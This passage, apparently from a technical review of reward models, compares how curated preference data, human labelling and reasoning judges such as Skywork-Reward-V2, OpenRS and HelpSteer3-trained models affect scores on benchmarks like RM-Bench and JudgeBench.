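| Precise instruction following | 66.2% | 49.1% | 40.0% | 41.9% | 54.4% | 55.3% |
| Mathematics | 77.6% | 77.0% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 96.7% | 94.0% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| Focus | 98.4% | 96.4% | 79.4% | 90.3% | 96.8% | 86.7% |
| Ties | 81.2% | 72.9% | 34.0% | 86.2% | 90.1% | 83.4% |
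| Average | 84.1% | 78.2% | 61.3% | 76.5% | 82.1% | 77.2% |

The Llama-3.1-8B model's two-point lead over LMUnit comes mainly from precise instruction following, where it scores 11.8 points higher. This is surprising, because a generative model can check a rule word by word, while a scalar model has to detect a violation in a single pass. The Qwen3-8B model scores 17 points lower in this domain though it was trained on the same pairs, so the curated data alone does not explain the result.

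Ties are the weak spot for Skywork-Reward-V2, especially for its small models. The Qwen3 models, ordered by size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, score 34.0%, 48.7%, 67.4% and 72.9%. The 1-billion-parameter Llama scores 43.1%. Even the Llama-3.1-8B model trails INF-ORM by five points and LMUnit by nine.

Training on preference pairs may contribute to this. The ties domain rewards similar scores for equally good answers, while the Bradley-Terry loss always pushes the two scores in a pair apart, and Skywork's annotators discarded the pairs they could not rank. But INF-ORM was also trained on ordered pairs and scored 86.2%, so a larger backbone seems to make up for much of the problem.

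### The standing in 2026

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., ICML 2026) describes the Llama-3.1-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 as the current leader of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

Developers of newer judges report outscoring the scalar models. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenRS, an Alibaba judge that uses an ordinary language model with no training for judging. The paper reports that OpenRS scored highest on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and PPE Preference, ahead of strong open scalar models and trained judges. Skywork's first place is consistent with this result if the leaderboard does not list OpenRS.

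OpenRS first identifies how the two answers differ. It then writes weighted criteria for those differences and compares the answers on each criterion, from −2 (first answer much worse) to 2 (first answer much better). A program combines the results into a weighted average:

s = Σ(weight · verdict) / Σ(weight)

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 3 and brevity a weight of 1. If the first answer is much more accurate but slightly too long, its verdicts are 2 and −1, so s = (3 · 2 − 1 · 1) / 4 = 1.25 and the first answer wins.

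Jia and colleagues used about 2,000 human-labelled preference pairs to improve the written guideline for choosing criteria, and did not change the judge's weights. Their results are therefore evidence that a judge can do without millions of curated pairs. They are weaker evidence about reasoning itself, because a larger model also has more knowledge. The judge used to test the guidelines was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, about 29 times as many as Skywork's largest models.

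Rubric-ARM, another 2026 judge, uses two models with 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbones. One writes criteria after seeing only the prompt, and the other applies them to both answers. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) alternate between training the two models and reward both when the verdict matches the label. They report an average gain of 4.7% on reward model benchmarks. The trained baselines they name, including RRM and RM-R1, are all judges of about the same size, so the gain does not show how Rubric-ARM compares with Skywork-Reward-V2.

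Of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, Wu and colleagues include only the Qwen3 versions in their comparison. They report a state-of-the-art average of 84.3% across three benchmarks for a hybrid mode of F/S-RM. This mode writes an analysis only when its first-token verdict is uncertain, which saves 22.5% of the tokens. On the same benchmarks, the published scores of Skywork's Llama-3.1-8B model average 89.7%.

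## What the Skywork ablations credit, and how much reasoning is in the labels

Liu and colleagues ran ablations to find out what accounts for Skywork-Reward-V2's benchmark scores. An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method and measures the effect. The main ones use an early mixture of 16 million pairs. Their scores are averages over six of the seven benchmarks, because RewardBench 2 had not come out yet.

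### Quantity without curation

The ablations suggest that quantity alone does not explain the result, even though the curated set contains over 300 times as many pairs as INF-ORM's training data. Adding uncurated pairs to the seed set over eight rounds raised the score only from 70.0 to 72.2. After a further 12 million uncurated pairs were added, the model was no better than the seed model.

Pooling public datasets does not help. Liu and colleagues trained one scalar model on each of 39 popular sets and one on all of them combined. The model trained on the combined set averaged 68.9% across all seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4% from the best single set, a mixture made for the small language model OLMo 2 1B. Models trained on twelve of the sets scored between 68.1% and 69.4%, so the choice among the better sets matters little.

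Random labelling errors are probably not the main reason. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the probability a model gives an answer equals the share of labels that favour it. If 59% of the labels on similar pairs are right, which is the rough estimate for Skywork's raw pool, the best-fitting score gap is log(0.59/0.41), or 0.36. At 86%, the estimate for the curated pairs, it is log(0.86/0.14), or 1.82. Random errors therefore shrink the gap, but the better answer still scores higher, and millions of pairs should be enough to average the errors out.

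Adding more pairs does not average out systematic labelling errors. If the labels are biased towards long answers, training on more of them reinforces that bias in the model. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models rely on irrelevant cues such as text format.

Curated pairs had a much larger effect. A preliminary 8-billion-parameter model passed INF-ORM's average of about 73.5 after training on 290,000 of them, or 1.8% of the early mixture. This shows that better pairs can make up for a backbone about one ninth the size of INF-ORM's. It does not show that fewer pairs are enough, because 290,000 is still almost four times as many as INF used.

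### Eight rounds with and without human guidance

The team also repeated Stage 1 without human guidance. They kept every pair whose label matched the current best reward model's ranking, and put the rest to a vote by language models given no human-labelled examples. Each version also had a variant that flipped the labels of the rejected pairs and returned them to the training data.

| Round | No curation | Language models only | Language models only, with flipped pairs | Human guidance | Human guidance, with flipped pairs |
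|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed set | 70.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

After eight rounds, filtering by language models had added 2.0 points, human guidance another 4.8, and flipping the rejected labels another 4.0. Without human guidance, flipping added only 0.3 points in the last round and lowered the score in seven of the nine measurements, probably because the unguided filter rejected too many correct labels, which were then reversed.

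Liu and colleagues put the benefit of human guidance at eight to nine points, but this includes the effect of flipping. The gap between the two versions without flipped pairs is 4.8 points. Liu and colleagues also describe the version without human guidance as plateauing at 74 to 75. It gained two points between the fourth and eighth rounds, so its progress was slow but had not clearly stopped. After eight rounds, it had only reached the level the human-guided version reached after one.

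The version without people still benefited from them indirectly, because it filtered pairs that the main pipeline had already collected through a search that started from the reward model's mistakes on human-labelled data. The table may therefore understate what people contributed. The team did not take this version into Stage 2, where the human-guided version made its largest gains.

### Tests of a single round

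Liu and colleagues varied the first round of Stage 1 to separate the effects of the pipeline's parts. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which may be due to chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the seed model. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs added another 0.9 points.

A separate test varied the help human annotators received. The same people labelled three different subsets, so they could not answer from memory. Before relabelling, reward models trained on the three subsets scored within 0.6 points of one another.

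| What the annotators had | Score | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, with the five attributes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The gain from unaided human labels is smaller than the 0.6-point spread between the subsets. About two thirds of the full gain came with the last step, when annotators got the verification protocol and its tools. In these results, "human curation" therefore mostly means people working with search engines and language models.

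The full gain of 3.2 points is the sum of 2.3 from human curation and 0.9 from similar examples. This is consistent with the set-up, in which the test of the annotators kept every other part of the final method.

These tests cover one round because rounds took a long time and each round's model determined the next round's data. Effects can therefore build up over several rounds without showing in one. Filtering by language models added almost nothing in the single-round test, but after eight rounds the model trained with it scored 2.0 points higher than one trained without curation. The filters also removed different numbers of pairs, and the team reports no repeated runs, so the ranking of the components is more reliable than the exact gains.

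### The 2024 pairs and the curated pairs on the same backbones

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained several backbones on version 0.2 of the 2024 Skywork pairs, the set that INF used. Liu and colleagues trained three of the same backbones on the curated pairs, so comparing the two sets of results allows a further check.

| Backbone | RM-Bench, 2024 pairs | RM-Bench, curated pairs | RewardBench 2, 2024 pairs | RewardBench 2, curated pairs |
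|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.9% | 76.2% | 71.5% | 66.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.9% | 86.1% | 77.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1% | 92.8% | 77.9% | 84.1% |

Training on the curated pairs raises Gemma 2 9B's RM-Bench score by 19 points. Part of this gain comes from how the subject areas are weighted. Counting every prompt equally, as the Skywork team appears to do, would raise the lower of the two scores to about 69% and reduce the gain to 17 points. A larger backbone did not make up for the lack of the curated pairs, since Gemma 2 27B scored only 67.7% after training on the 2024 pairs.

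The gains on RewardBench 2 are much smaller, and Gemma 2 2B does worse with the curated pairs. One reason may be weak results on questions with several right answers, which the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 models also had. Training settings matter too, since Skywork's own 2024 model scored 71.8%, six points below Wang and colleagues' model, with the same Llama backbone and the same pairs. A gap of that size between teams is therefore weak evidence about the data, but the gains on RM-Bench are too large to dismiss for this reason.

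The comparison also changes the number of pairs, from about 77,000 to 26 million, so it cannot separate the effect of the curated set's quality from the effect of its size.

### Reweighting existing pairs

A developer can also keep the old pairs and change how much each one counts. In *Patterning in Practice*, the aim was to reduce style bias. The method has four steps:

1. **Train.** The team trains a reward model on the 2024 pairs in the usual way.
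2. **Sample.** A program generates many slightly different versions of the model that still fit the training data, and records each version's loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons.
3. **Weight.** Pairs whose loss tends to rise and fall with the Hard loss gain weight. Pairs whose loss follows the Easy loss lose weight, because style cues help on the Easy comparisons.
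4. **Retrain.** The team trains a new model with these weights. If a weight is negative, they swap the chosen and rejected answers.

The central quantity in the third step is the susceptibility of a benchmark loss φ to a training pair z:

susceptibility = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L)

Here ℓ_z is the Bradley-Terry loss on the pair, L is the average training loss, and the covariance is taken over the sampled versions of the model. If φ and ℓ_z rise and fall together, the susceptibility is negative, and giving the pair more weight should lower φ.

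The team tried a simple target with three losses, one for each difficulty level, and a finer target with fifteen losses, split by subject as well as difficulty.

| Gemma 2 9B | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Weights from 3 losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Weights from 15 losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

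The simple target raised accuracy on the Hard comparisons by 14.2 points and lowered it on the Easy ones by 14.0, so the average hardly changed. The finer target raised the average by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3. The team took its targets from RM-Bench, so the gains on that benchmark are not independent evidence of a better model.

The simple target also reduced accuracy on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy comparisons. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer is a short refusal and the chosen answer is at least twice as long. The method had sharply reduced the weights of these pairs and reversed the labels of 27% of them. Resetting the weights to 1 recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy and kept the gain on Hard.

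Reweighting changed the score on the Normal comparisons, where style gives no clue, by at most 1.5 points. With the Llama 3.1 8B backbone, training on the 2024 pairs gave 71.5% on Normal, and training on the curated pairs gave 95.0%. Both reweighting and the curated set made the model rely less on style, but only the curated set made it much better at recognising correct answers.

A different method can learn how much weight to give each preference vote for a particular subject. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) started with about 155,000 Chatbot Arena votes and a small set of trusted pairs. They trained a reward model, calculated how a small change in each vote's weight would affect the loss on the trusted pairs, adjusted the weights, and repeated.

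For mathematics, science and code, this lowered the loss on held-out pairs from 0.66 to 0.56, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The typical probability the model gave to the right answer therefore rose from about 52% to 57%. The weights came from a 0.5-billion-parameter model but also helped models with up to 7 billion parameters.

Driss and colleagues also found that setting aside 250 of the trusted pairs to learn the weights, and training on the rest, worked better than training on all of them. Skywork's pipeline likewise uses a small trusted set to guide the selection of a much larger one. The sizes of the two results are hard to compare because Driss and colleagues report losses on their own test pairs, not scores on the seven benchmarks.

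### Which preferences improve with more data

The failure of Skywork's uncurated pool does not mean that raw preference data never helps. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, built 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each question they took two answers with different vote totals and labelled the one with more votes as chosen. They trained scalar models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tracked the loss on three groups of tests:

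- **Adversarial tests** contain answers with planted errors, or well-written answers that miss the point. The loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- **Objective tests** have checkable answers. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on harder ones such as graduate-level science, and the smallest model improved on none.
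- **Subjective tests** use Chatbot Arena votes, expert ratings and GPT-4's ratings. More data did not lower the loss at any size.

The team attributes the subjective results partly to style. Early in training, the model ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the chosen answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. Further training improved only the second figure. The model gradually relied less on length, while the Arena voters and GPT-4 still tended to favor longer answers.

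These results qualify the Skywork ablation. The source of the pairs matters. 800,000 pairs from StackExchange gave 72.5% on RM-Bench, while equally large sets from Reddit and Quora gave about 61%. Model size matters too. Liu and colleagues tested uncurated data only on a small backbone, and a 72-billion-parameter model might have learned more from it about questions with checkable answers.

Skywork's results suggest that reward models can get better at predicting human preferences with more data if the labels are consistent. On PPE Preference, its Llama-3.1-8B model from 2024 scored 62.2%, and the Skywork-Reward-V2 model with the same backbone scored 77.3%. Some of that gain may come from Arena votes in the public training data, which resemble the votes in the benchmark.

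Raw forum votes are also most useful where better pairs are scarce. Wang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model on ordinary preference data, with and without the forum training first. The forum training raised accuracy on PPE's knowledge questions from 70.2% to 75.0% when the ordinary data was 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, but only from 79.0% to 79.3% when it was 800,000 pairs from another set.

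### The reasoning inside the labels

The ablations indicate that Skywork-Reward-V2 performs well because of its labels. Reasoning models helped produce many of those labels, so the scalar model arguably still relies on reasoning. People and language models did that reasoning before training, when they worked out which answer was better, and the scalar model learned from their conclusions.

Suppose a reasoning model writes 3,000 tokens to find the one faulty step in a proof. The label records only that the other answer is better. A scalar model trained on many such labels can learn to recognise common signs of a faulty proof in a single pass, which is a form of distillation. The developer runs the long analysis once, when labelling the pair, whereas a reasoning judge runs one for every comparison.

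Several details of the project support this argument. From the start, the labelling models included o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Human annotators could consult DeepSeek-R1 and all of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, and most of the benefit of human curation appeared only with the protocol that allowed such tools. Liu and colleagues write that language models are more reliable than their human annotators on mathematics and code, and recommend models with strong reasoning for this work.

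The Skywork paper also lists stronger annotators from a final stage, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 with web search. Some of these cannot have influenced the models released in July 2025. For example, the list includes OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which came out in August.

The team also tested the labelling models as a single judge, combining their verdicts much as they had during curation. The Llama-3.1-8B scalar model can be seen as distilled from this ensemble.

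| Benchmark | Ensemble of annotators | Llama-3.1-8B student | Student's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 89.6% | 83.4% | −6.2 |
| JudgeBench | 87.8% | 80.0% | −7.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 83.2% | 84.1% | +0.9 |
| PPE Preference | 75.7% | 77.3% | +1.6 |
| RewardBench | 93.9% | 96.4% | +2.5 |
| RMB | 82.6% | 86.4% | +3.8 |
| RM-Bench | 89.0% | 92.8% | +3.8 |
| Average | 86.0% | 85.8% | −0.2 |

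The averages are almost equal, although the student has only 8 billion parameters and generates no text. Liu and colleagues describe the training as "distilling knowledge from LLMs into a trained reward model".

The ensemble leads on the two benchmarks with the hardest checkable questions, where distillation should work least well. A scalar model can learn a fact or a common sign of error from labels, but a new logic puzzle still requires step-by-step reasoning. The version trained with flipped pairs narrows the gaps to 2.4 points on PPE Correctness and 4.4 on JudgeBench, so better labels can replace some of this reasoning, though here they did not replace all of it.

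The student leads on the tests of taste and style, so it learned something the ensemble did not provide. Possible sources are the human labels and the original datasets. The original datasets supplied most of the Stage 2 labels and may have taught the student the GPT-4 habits that score well on RMB.

### Why language models' labels were not enough

In Stage 1, filtering by language models alone reached 74.2 after eight rounds, against 79.0 with human guidance. This gap suggests that the reasoning of language models does not explain the whole result.

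Driss and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, relabel Arena pairs. Its choices matched the human votes 68% of the time. A reward model trained on 110,000 of these labels did worse than one trained on 45,000 human votes. Simply combining the two sets did not beat the human votes alone, but combining them with learned weights did best. The machine labels contained useful information, but extracting it required trusted human data. Many of the mismatches may be differences of taste rather than errors by Gemini.

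Skywork's annotation data shows where people contributed most. The team had different groups relabel pairs from the human-verified set and measured how often each group reproduced the original labels.

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
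| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

People alone matched the verified labels more often than language models alone did, by 6 points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones. Adding language models to human work helped mainly on objective pairs. The comparison is partly circular because people with access to language models produced the verified labels. This should favour the combined methods, but it makes the lead of unaided people over unaided models more convincing.

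When the best Stage 1 model was used as the Stage 2 filter, people agreed with 78% of the labels it kept and 79% of those it reversed, six and nine points below the rates for the gold reward model. Two of Skywork's 2024 reward models, used together as a filter, reached 71% and 60%. The Stage 1 model had learned from labels that language models produced from prompts with human examples. The gold reward model, which had learned from people's labels, was the better filter, even though it probably had far fewer labels to learn from.

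This reply to the distillation argument has a weakness. Liu and colleagues could not afford to use the latest reasoning models for automatic labelling at scale, and they suggest that the limits of their language models may explain the poor results. The ensemble averaged 86.0% on the benchmarks, but language models alone reproduced only 75% of the objective labels and 63% of the subjective ones. The gap may be because the benchmark pairs are clearer than ordinary training pairs, as the team's reading of the test sets suggests, or because the ensemble was stronger than the models that did the early labelling. In the second case, stronger labellers might need less human help.

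The distillation argument also applies to the judges. RM-R1 learned from analyses by Claude and o3, and RRM started from backbones trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Both scalar models and judges therefore benefited from larger models' reasoning during training, but only the judges also reason when they compare two new answers.

All the Skywork ablations used scalar models, so they did not test whether that second round of reasoning would add anything. They explain much of the gain from curation (C − A in the two-by-two design), but D, the score of a reasoning judge trained on the same curated pairs, is still unknown. If the judge scored no higher than the scalar model, the labels would already contain most of the benefit of reasoning. If it led on JudgeBench and PPE Correctness, as the ensemble does, some of the reasoning would still have to happen during judging.

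The experiment could use the first 290,000 curated pairs instead of all 26 million. Those pairs were enough for a scalar model to outperform INF-ORM, and DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning used only 237,000. With eight 1,000-token analyses per pair, one pass would generate about 2.3 billion tokens, compared with about 208 billion for the full set.

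## HelpSteer3-Preference: one human-labelled dataset, two kinds of model

NVIDIA had already run a small version of that experiment in 2025. Wang and colleagues collected HelpSteer3-Preference, a set of 40,476 preference pairs labelled only by people, and trained both scalar models and reasoning judges on it and on its smaller predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference. Their results therefore fill all four cells of the two-by-two design, though the judges and the scalar models have different backbones.

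### How people labelled the pairs

The prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and 17 language models wrote the answers. Three of the four subsets required specialist annotators.

| Subset | Pairs | Requirement for annotators |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No specialist qualification |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in one of 13 languages |
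| STEM (science, technology, engineering, mathematics) | 4,918 | A degree in a relevant subject |

More than 6,400 people took part. They could search the web but not use language models, and the two contractors that managed them took measures to enforce this.

Three to five people judged each pair independently. Each gave a score from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so annotators had to pick a side unless they marked both answers as invalid. The team then processed the scores in four steps:

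1. Drop the pair if anyone marked both answers as invalid.
2. Keep the three scores that lie closest together.
3. Drop the pair if those three scores differ by more than 2.
4. Average the three scores and round to the nearest whole number. A result of 0 counts as a tie, and the scalar models do not train on ties.

| Scores | Three closest | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 1 | Second answer is better (2) |
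| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | Dropped |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | Tie (0) |

For every pair that a scalar model trains on, the three remaining annotators agree on the winner. Their scores are within 2 points of one another, so they can have different signs only if each score is −1 or 1. The average then rounds to 0, and the pair is left out of training.

The filter also makes the annotators appear to agree more than they did. Wang and colleagues used nearly the same procedure in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where it raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, with 1 being perfect agreement and 0 being chance. HelpSteer3 reaches 0.89 after filtering. In the first example above, one annotator strongly preferred the first answer, but the final label does not record this.

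### The data swap

To compare datasets, the team trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 backbone on each one for one pass. They used the Bradley-Terry loss multiplied by the grade, as INF had.

| Training data | Pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual subset | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3, three English subsets | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, all subsets | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |
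| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF's graded pairs | about 77,000 | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Skywork's 2024 pairs | about 77,000 | 73.6% | 64.9% |

Wang and colleagues report that HelpSteer3 beats the best alternative, HelpSteer2, by more than five points on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. But those two leads come from different models. The team trained nine scalar models on different parts of HelpSteer3, and selecting the best of nine for each benchmark favours the new dataset. On average, the nine models lead HelpSteer2 by 0.6 points on RM-Bench and 1.9 on JudgeBench. The model trained on all of HelpSteer3 leads by 1.2 points on RM-Bench and 0.3 on JudgeBench, where 0.3 points is one pair out of 350.

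Training on the full HelpSteer3-Preference dataset instead of HelpSteer2 raised the RM-Bench score by 8.6 points in mathematics, but lowered it by 4.0 points in chat and 2.4 in safety.

Training on all of HelpSteer3, rather than a subset, still gives scores 4.9 points higher on RM-Bench and 4.0 higher on JudgeBench than training on the Skywork pairs, most of which an earlier reward model labelled. HelpSteer3 has about half as many pairs. Training on HelpSteer2, which has about an eighth as many, gives scores 3.7 points higher than Skywork on both benchmarks. The Skywork set includes pairs from the original HelpSteer2, so adding some 70,000 others, mostly with machine labels, seems to have lowered scores overall. The training loss may explain part of the difference, because only the HelpSteer pairs have grades.

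### Why the multilingual subset won on RM-Bench

Surprisingly, the scalar model with the best score on RM-Bench, which is in English, was trained on 8,063 pairs in other languages. The results at each difficulty level suggest that the model learned less style bias from these pairs.

| Scalar model trained on | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual subset | 86.5% | 85.4% | 80.0% |
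| English subsets | 92.1% | 85.7% | 71.1% |
| Code subset only | 94.0% | 82.1% | 52.2% |

On the Normal comparisons, where style doesn't indicate which answer is right, the multilingual and English models are almost equally accurate. Each is right about 85% of the time when both answers are short. When the wrong answer is long, the English model's accuracy falls to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's falls only to 78.3%.

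The annotators' preferences probably explain this. Preferred answers are on average 3.6% longer than the others in the multilingual subset and 8.7% to 19.4% longer in the English subsets, with the largest gap in code. Formatting fits this explanation less well, because the preferred answers' excess of headings and bold text over the others is larger in the multilingual subset than in the English subsets.

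Using the English reward model for RLHF also made the trained chatbot's answers longer. Its answers to the 500 difficult requests in the Arena Hard test grew from about 3,000 to 10,200 characters. With the multilingual reward model, their length barely changed.

The code subset shows that careful, valid human labels can still lower a model's benchmark score. NVIDIA told its code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, which is sensible for real software. RM-Bench counts only correctness, and the model trained on the code subset alone scored just 65.5% on the benchmark's code section.

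One model wrote both answers in each JudgeBench pair, so resisting length bias is less of an advantage there. The English model leads the multilingual one by 4.3 points on that benchmark. Even on RM-Bench, the multilingual model's 2.5-point lead shrinks to about one point when all prompts are weighted equally.

### The reasoning swap

The team's judge analyses each answer, rates its helpfulness from 1 to 5, and then ranks the pair from 1 (first answer much better) to 6 (second much better). Training uses GRPO, the algorithm behind the other reasoning judges, with eight analyses per prompt. The reward measures how far the judge's numbers are from the human ones:

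reward = −100 · I − |h₁ − h₁\*| − |h₂ − h₂\*| − |r − r\*|

Here h₁ and h₂ are the helpfulness ratings, r is the ranking, and the asterisks mark the human values. I is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose people rated two answers 5 and 2 and gave the pair a ranking of 1. A judge that gives ratings of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2 receives −2.

Unlike most of the other judges, this one gets partial credit for near misses, even when it picks the wrong winner. If it scores a pair 3 when the correct score is 4, it reverses the verdict but loses only one point, the same as if it scores a pair 1 when the correct score is 2.

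The team first trained a judge on the same 70-billion-parameter backbone as the scalar models, but it performed poorly. They then switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a smaller model that NVIDIA had derived from that backbone and trained further on reasoning tasks. All four columns below use the whole of HelpSteer3.

| | Scalar, 70B | Judge, same 70B | Judge, 49B reasoning backbone | The same, 32 runs |
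|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RM-Bench** | 78.5% | 72.5% | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| Chat | 73.6% | 66.7% | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| Mathematics | 82.7% | 70.8% | 91.4% | 92.7% |
| Code | 66.1% | 61.0% | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| Safety | 91.4% | 91.4% | 90.6% | 92.1% |
| **JudgeBench** | 68.9% | 53.4% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Knowledge | 63.0% | 54.5% | 71.4% | 70.8% |
| Reasoning | 69.4% | 45.9% | 73.5% | 83.7% |
| Mathematics | 82.1% | 69.6% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
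| Coding | 71.4% | 45.2% | 76.2% | 83.3% |

The judge, trained on the same pairs and backbone as the scalar model, scored 6.0 points lower on RM-Bench and 15.5 points lower on JudgeBench. Part of the JudgeBench gap may come from that benchmark's two-order rule, which the team seems to have applied, since the judge scored below 50% on reasoning and coding.

An earlier NVIDIA test supports the same conclusion. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 version of the 70-billion-parameter backbone to write justifications like the annotators' before naming the better response. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, against 90.0% for a version that named the better response immediately and 92.7% for a scalar model. The test used no reinforcement learning, and the annotators wrote their justifications to explain choices they had already made, so imitating them may not have taught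 the model how to find errors.

The result reverses with the reasoning backbone, as the judge then scores 4.2 points higher than the scalar model on RM-Bench and 6.2 points higher on JudgeBench. All of the gain on RM-Bench is in mathematics and code, as with RM-R1 and BR-RM.

Averaging the scores from 32 runs adds another 1.3 points on RM-Bench and 3.5 on JudgeBench. It helps most on JudgeBench's reasoning problems, where it gets ten more out of 98 correct, and doesn't improve results on the knowledge questions.

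### How many points each swap is worth

Comparing the two HelpSteer datasets gives a gain from reasoning and a gain from data on each benchmark.

| | Scalar, 70B | Judge, 49B | Gain from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2 | 77.3% | 81.7% | 4.4 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3 | 78.5% | 82.7% | 4.2 |
| Gain from HelpSteer3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | |
| JudgeBench, HelpSteer2 | 68.6% | 72.0% | 3.4 |
| JudgeBench, HelpSteer3 | 68.9% | 75.1% | 6.2 |
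| Gain from HelpSteer3 | 0.3 | 3.1 | |

In this comparison, switching from a scalar model to a judge adds three to six points, while switching from HelpSteer2 to HelpSteer3 adds at most about three. With HelpSteer3, the judge's lead stays the same on RM-Bench and grows by only about ten pairs on JudgeBench, whereas it would shrink if better labels made reasoning redundant. HelpSteer2 was already a careful dataset, so the table cannot show what happens when the starting data is poor. A scalar model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 4.9 and 4.0 points higher on the two benchmarks than one trained on the Skywork pairs, which is close to the judge's gain. The team did not train a judge on the Skywork pairs.

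The comparison also depends on the choice of subset. When Wang and colleagues compare the best judge on each benchmark with the best scalar model, the judges lead by only 1.8 points on RM-Bench and 1.4 on JudgeBench. On the three English subsets, the scalar model beats the judge on JudgeBench by 0.3 points.

Several differences remain between the judges and the scalar models:

- **Backbone.** The judges have a smaller backbone with extra training in reasoning. The team reports no scalar model built on it.
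- **Labels.** The judges also learn from the helpfulness ratings, which the scalar models never see.
- **Input.** The judges see both answers at once.
- **Training.** The judges made two to four passes over the data. On all of HelpSteer3, training a judge took 3,264 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with 30 for the scalar model.

The backbone is the most serious of these. Changing it raised the judge's scores by 10.2 points on RM-Bench and 21.7 on JudgeBench, more than any change of dataset did for the scalar models. The judge's lead therefore combines the effects of written reasoning and of a backbone that NVIDIA had trained to reason. Training a scalar model on the 49-billion-parameter backbone would have separated the two effects.

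### Labels without language models

No language model labelled the pairs in HelpSteer3, yet scalar models trained on them were better than those trained on INF's and Skywork's largely machine-labelled sets. A dataset can therefore beat those two without any reasoning by language models. This makes HelpSteer3 a useful test of the distillation argument, which holds that a scalar model does well because reasoning models helped to label its data.

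A broader version of the argument still holds, because the annotators also reasoned about the pairs. They wrote a sentence or two to justify each preference, and 62% of the justifications for STEM pairs contain words about correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing".

The result also doesn't rule out that language models' help improved Skywork-Reward-V2. Its Llama-3.1-8B model scores 92.8% on RM-Bench, while the best HelpSteer3 scalar model scores about 84% when every prompt counts equally. On JudgeBench, with every pair counted equally, the Skywork model scores 78.6% and the HelpSteer3 model 73.7%. The Skywork model has about a ninth of the parameters but trained on over 600 times as many pairs, so the gap could come from more data as well as from better labels.

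A follow-up, *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the annotators knew more than their preference scores recorded. It used the written feedback that people had given on the same answers. A language model without special training in reasoning turned this feedback into yes-or-no statements, such as whether the code is readable, and had to quote the passage that supported each one. The team kept only statements on which the annotators broadly agreed, which cut the total from 1.2 million to about 100,000.

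Reward models trained on these statements reached 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues report that the method can outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on matched data. A language model helped prepare the labels by extracting people's judgements, but it did not choose which answer was better.

### Skywork's much lower score for the same data

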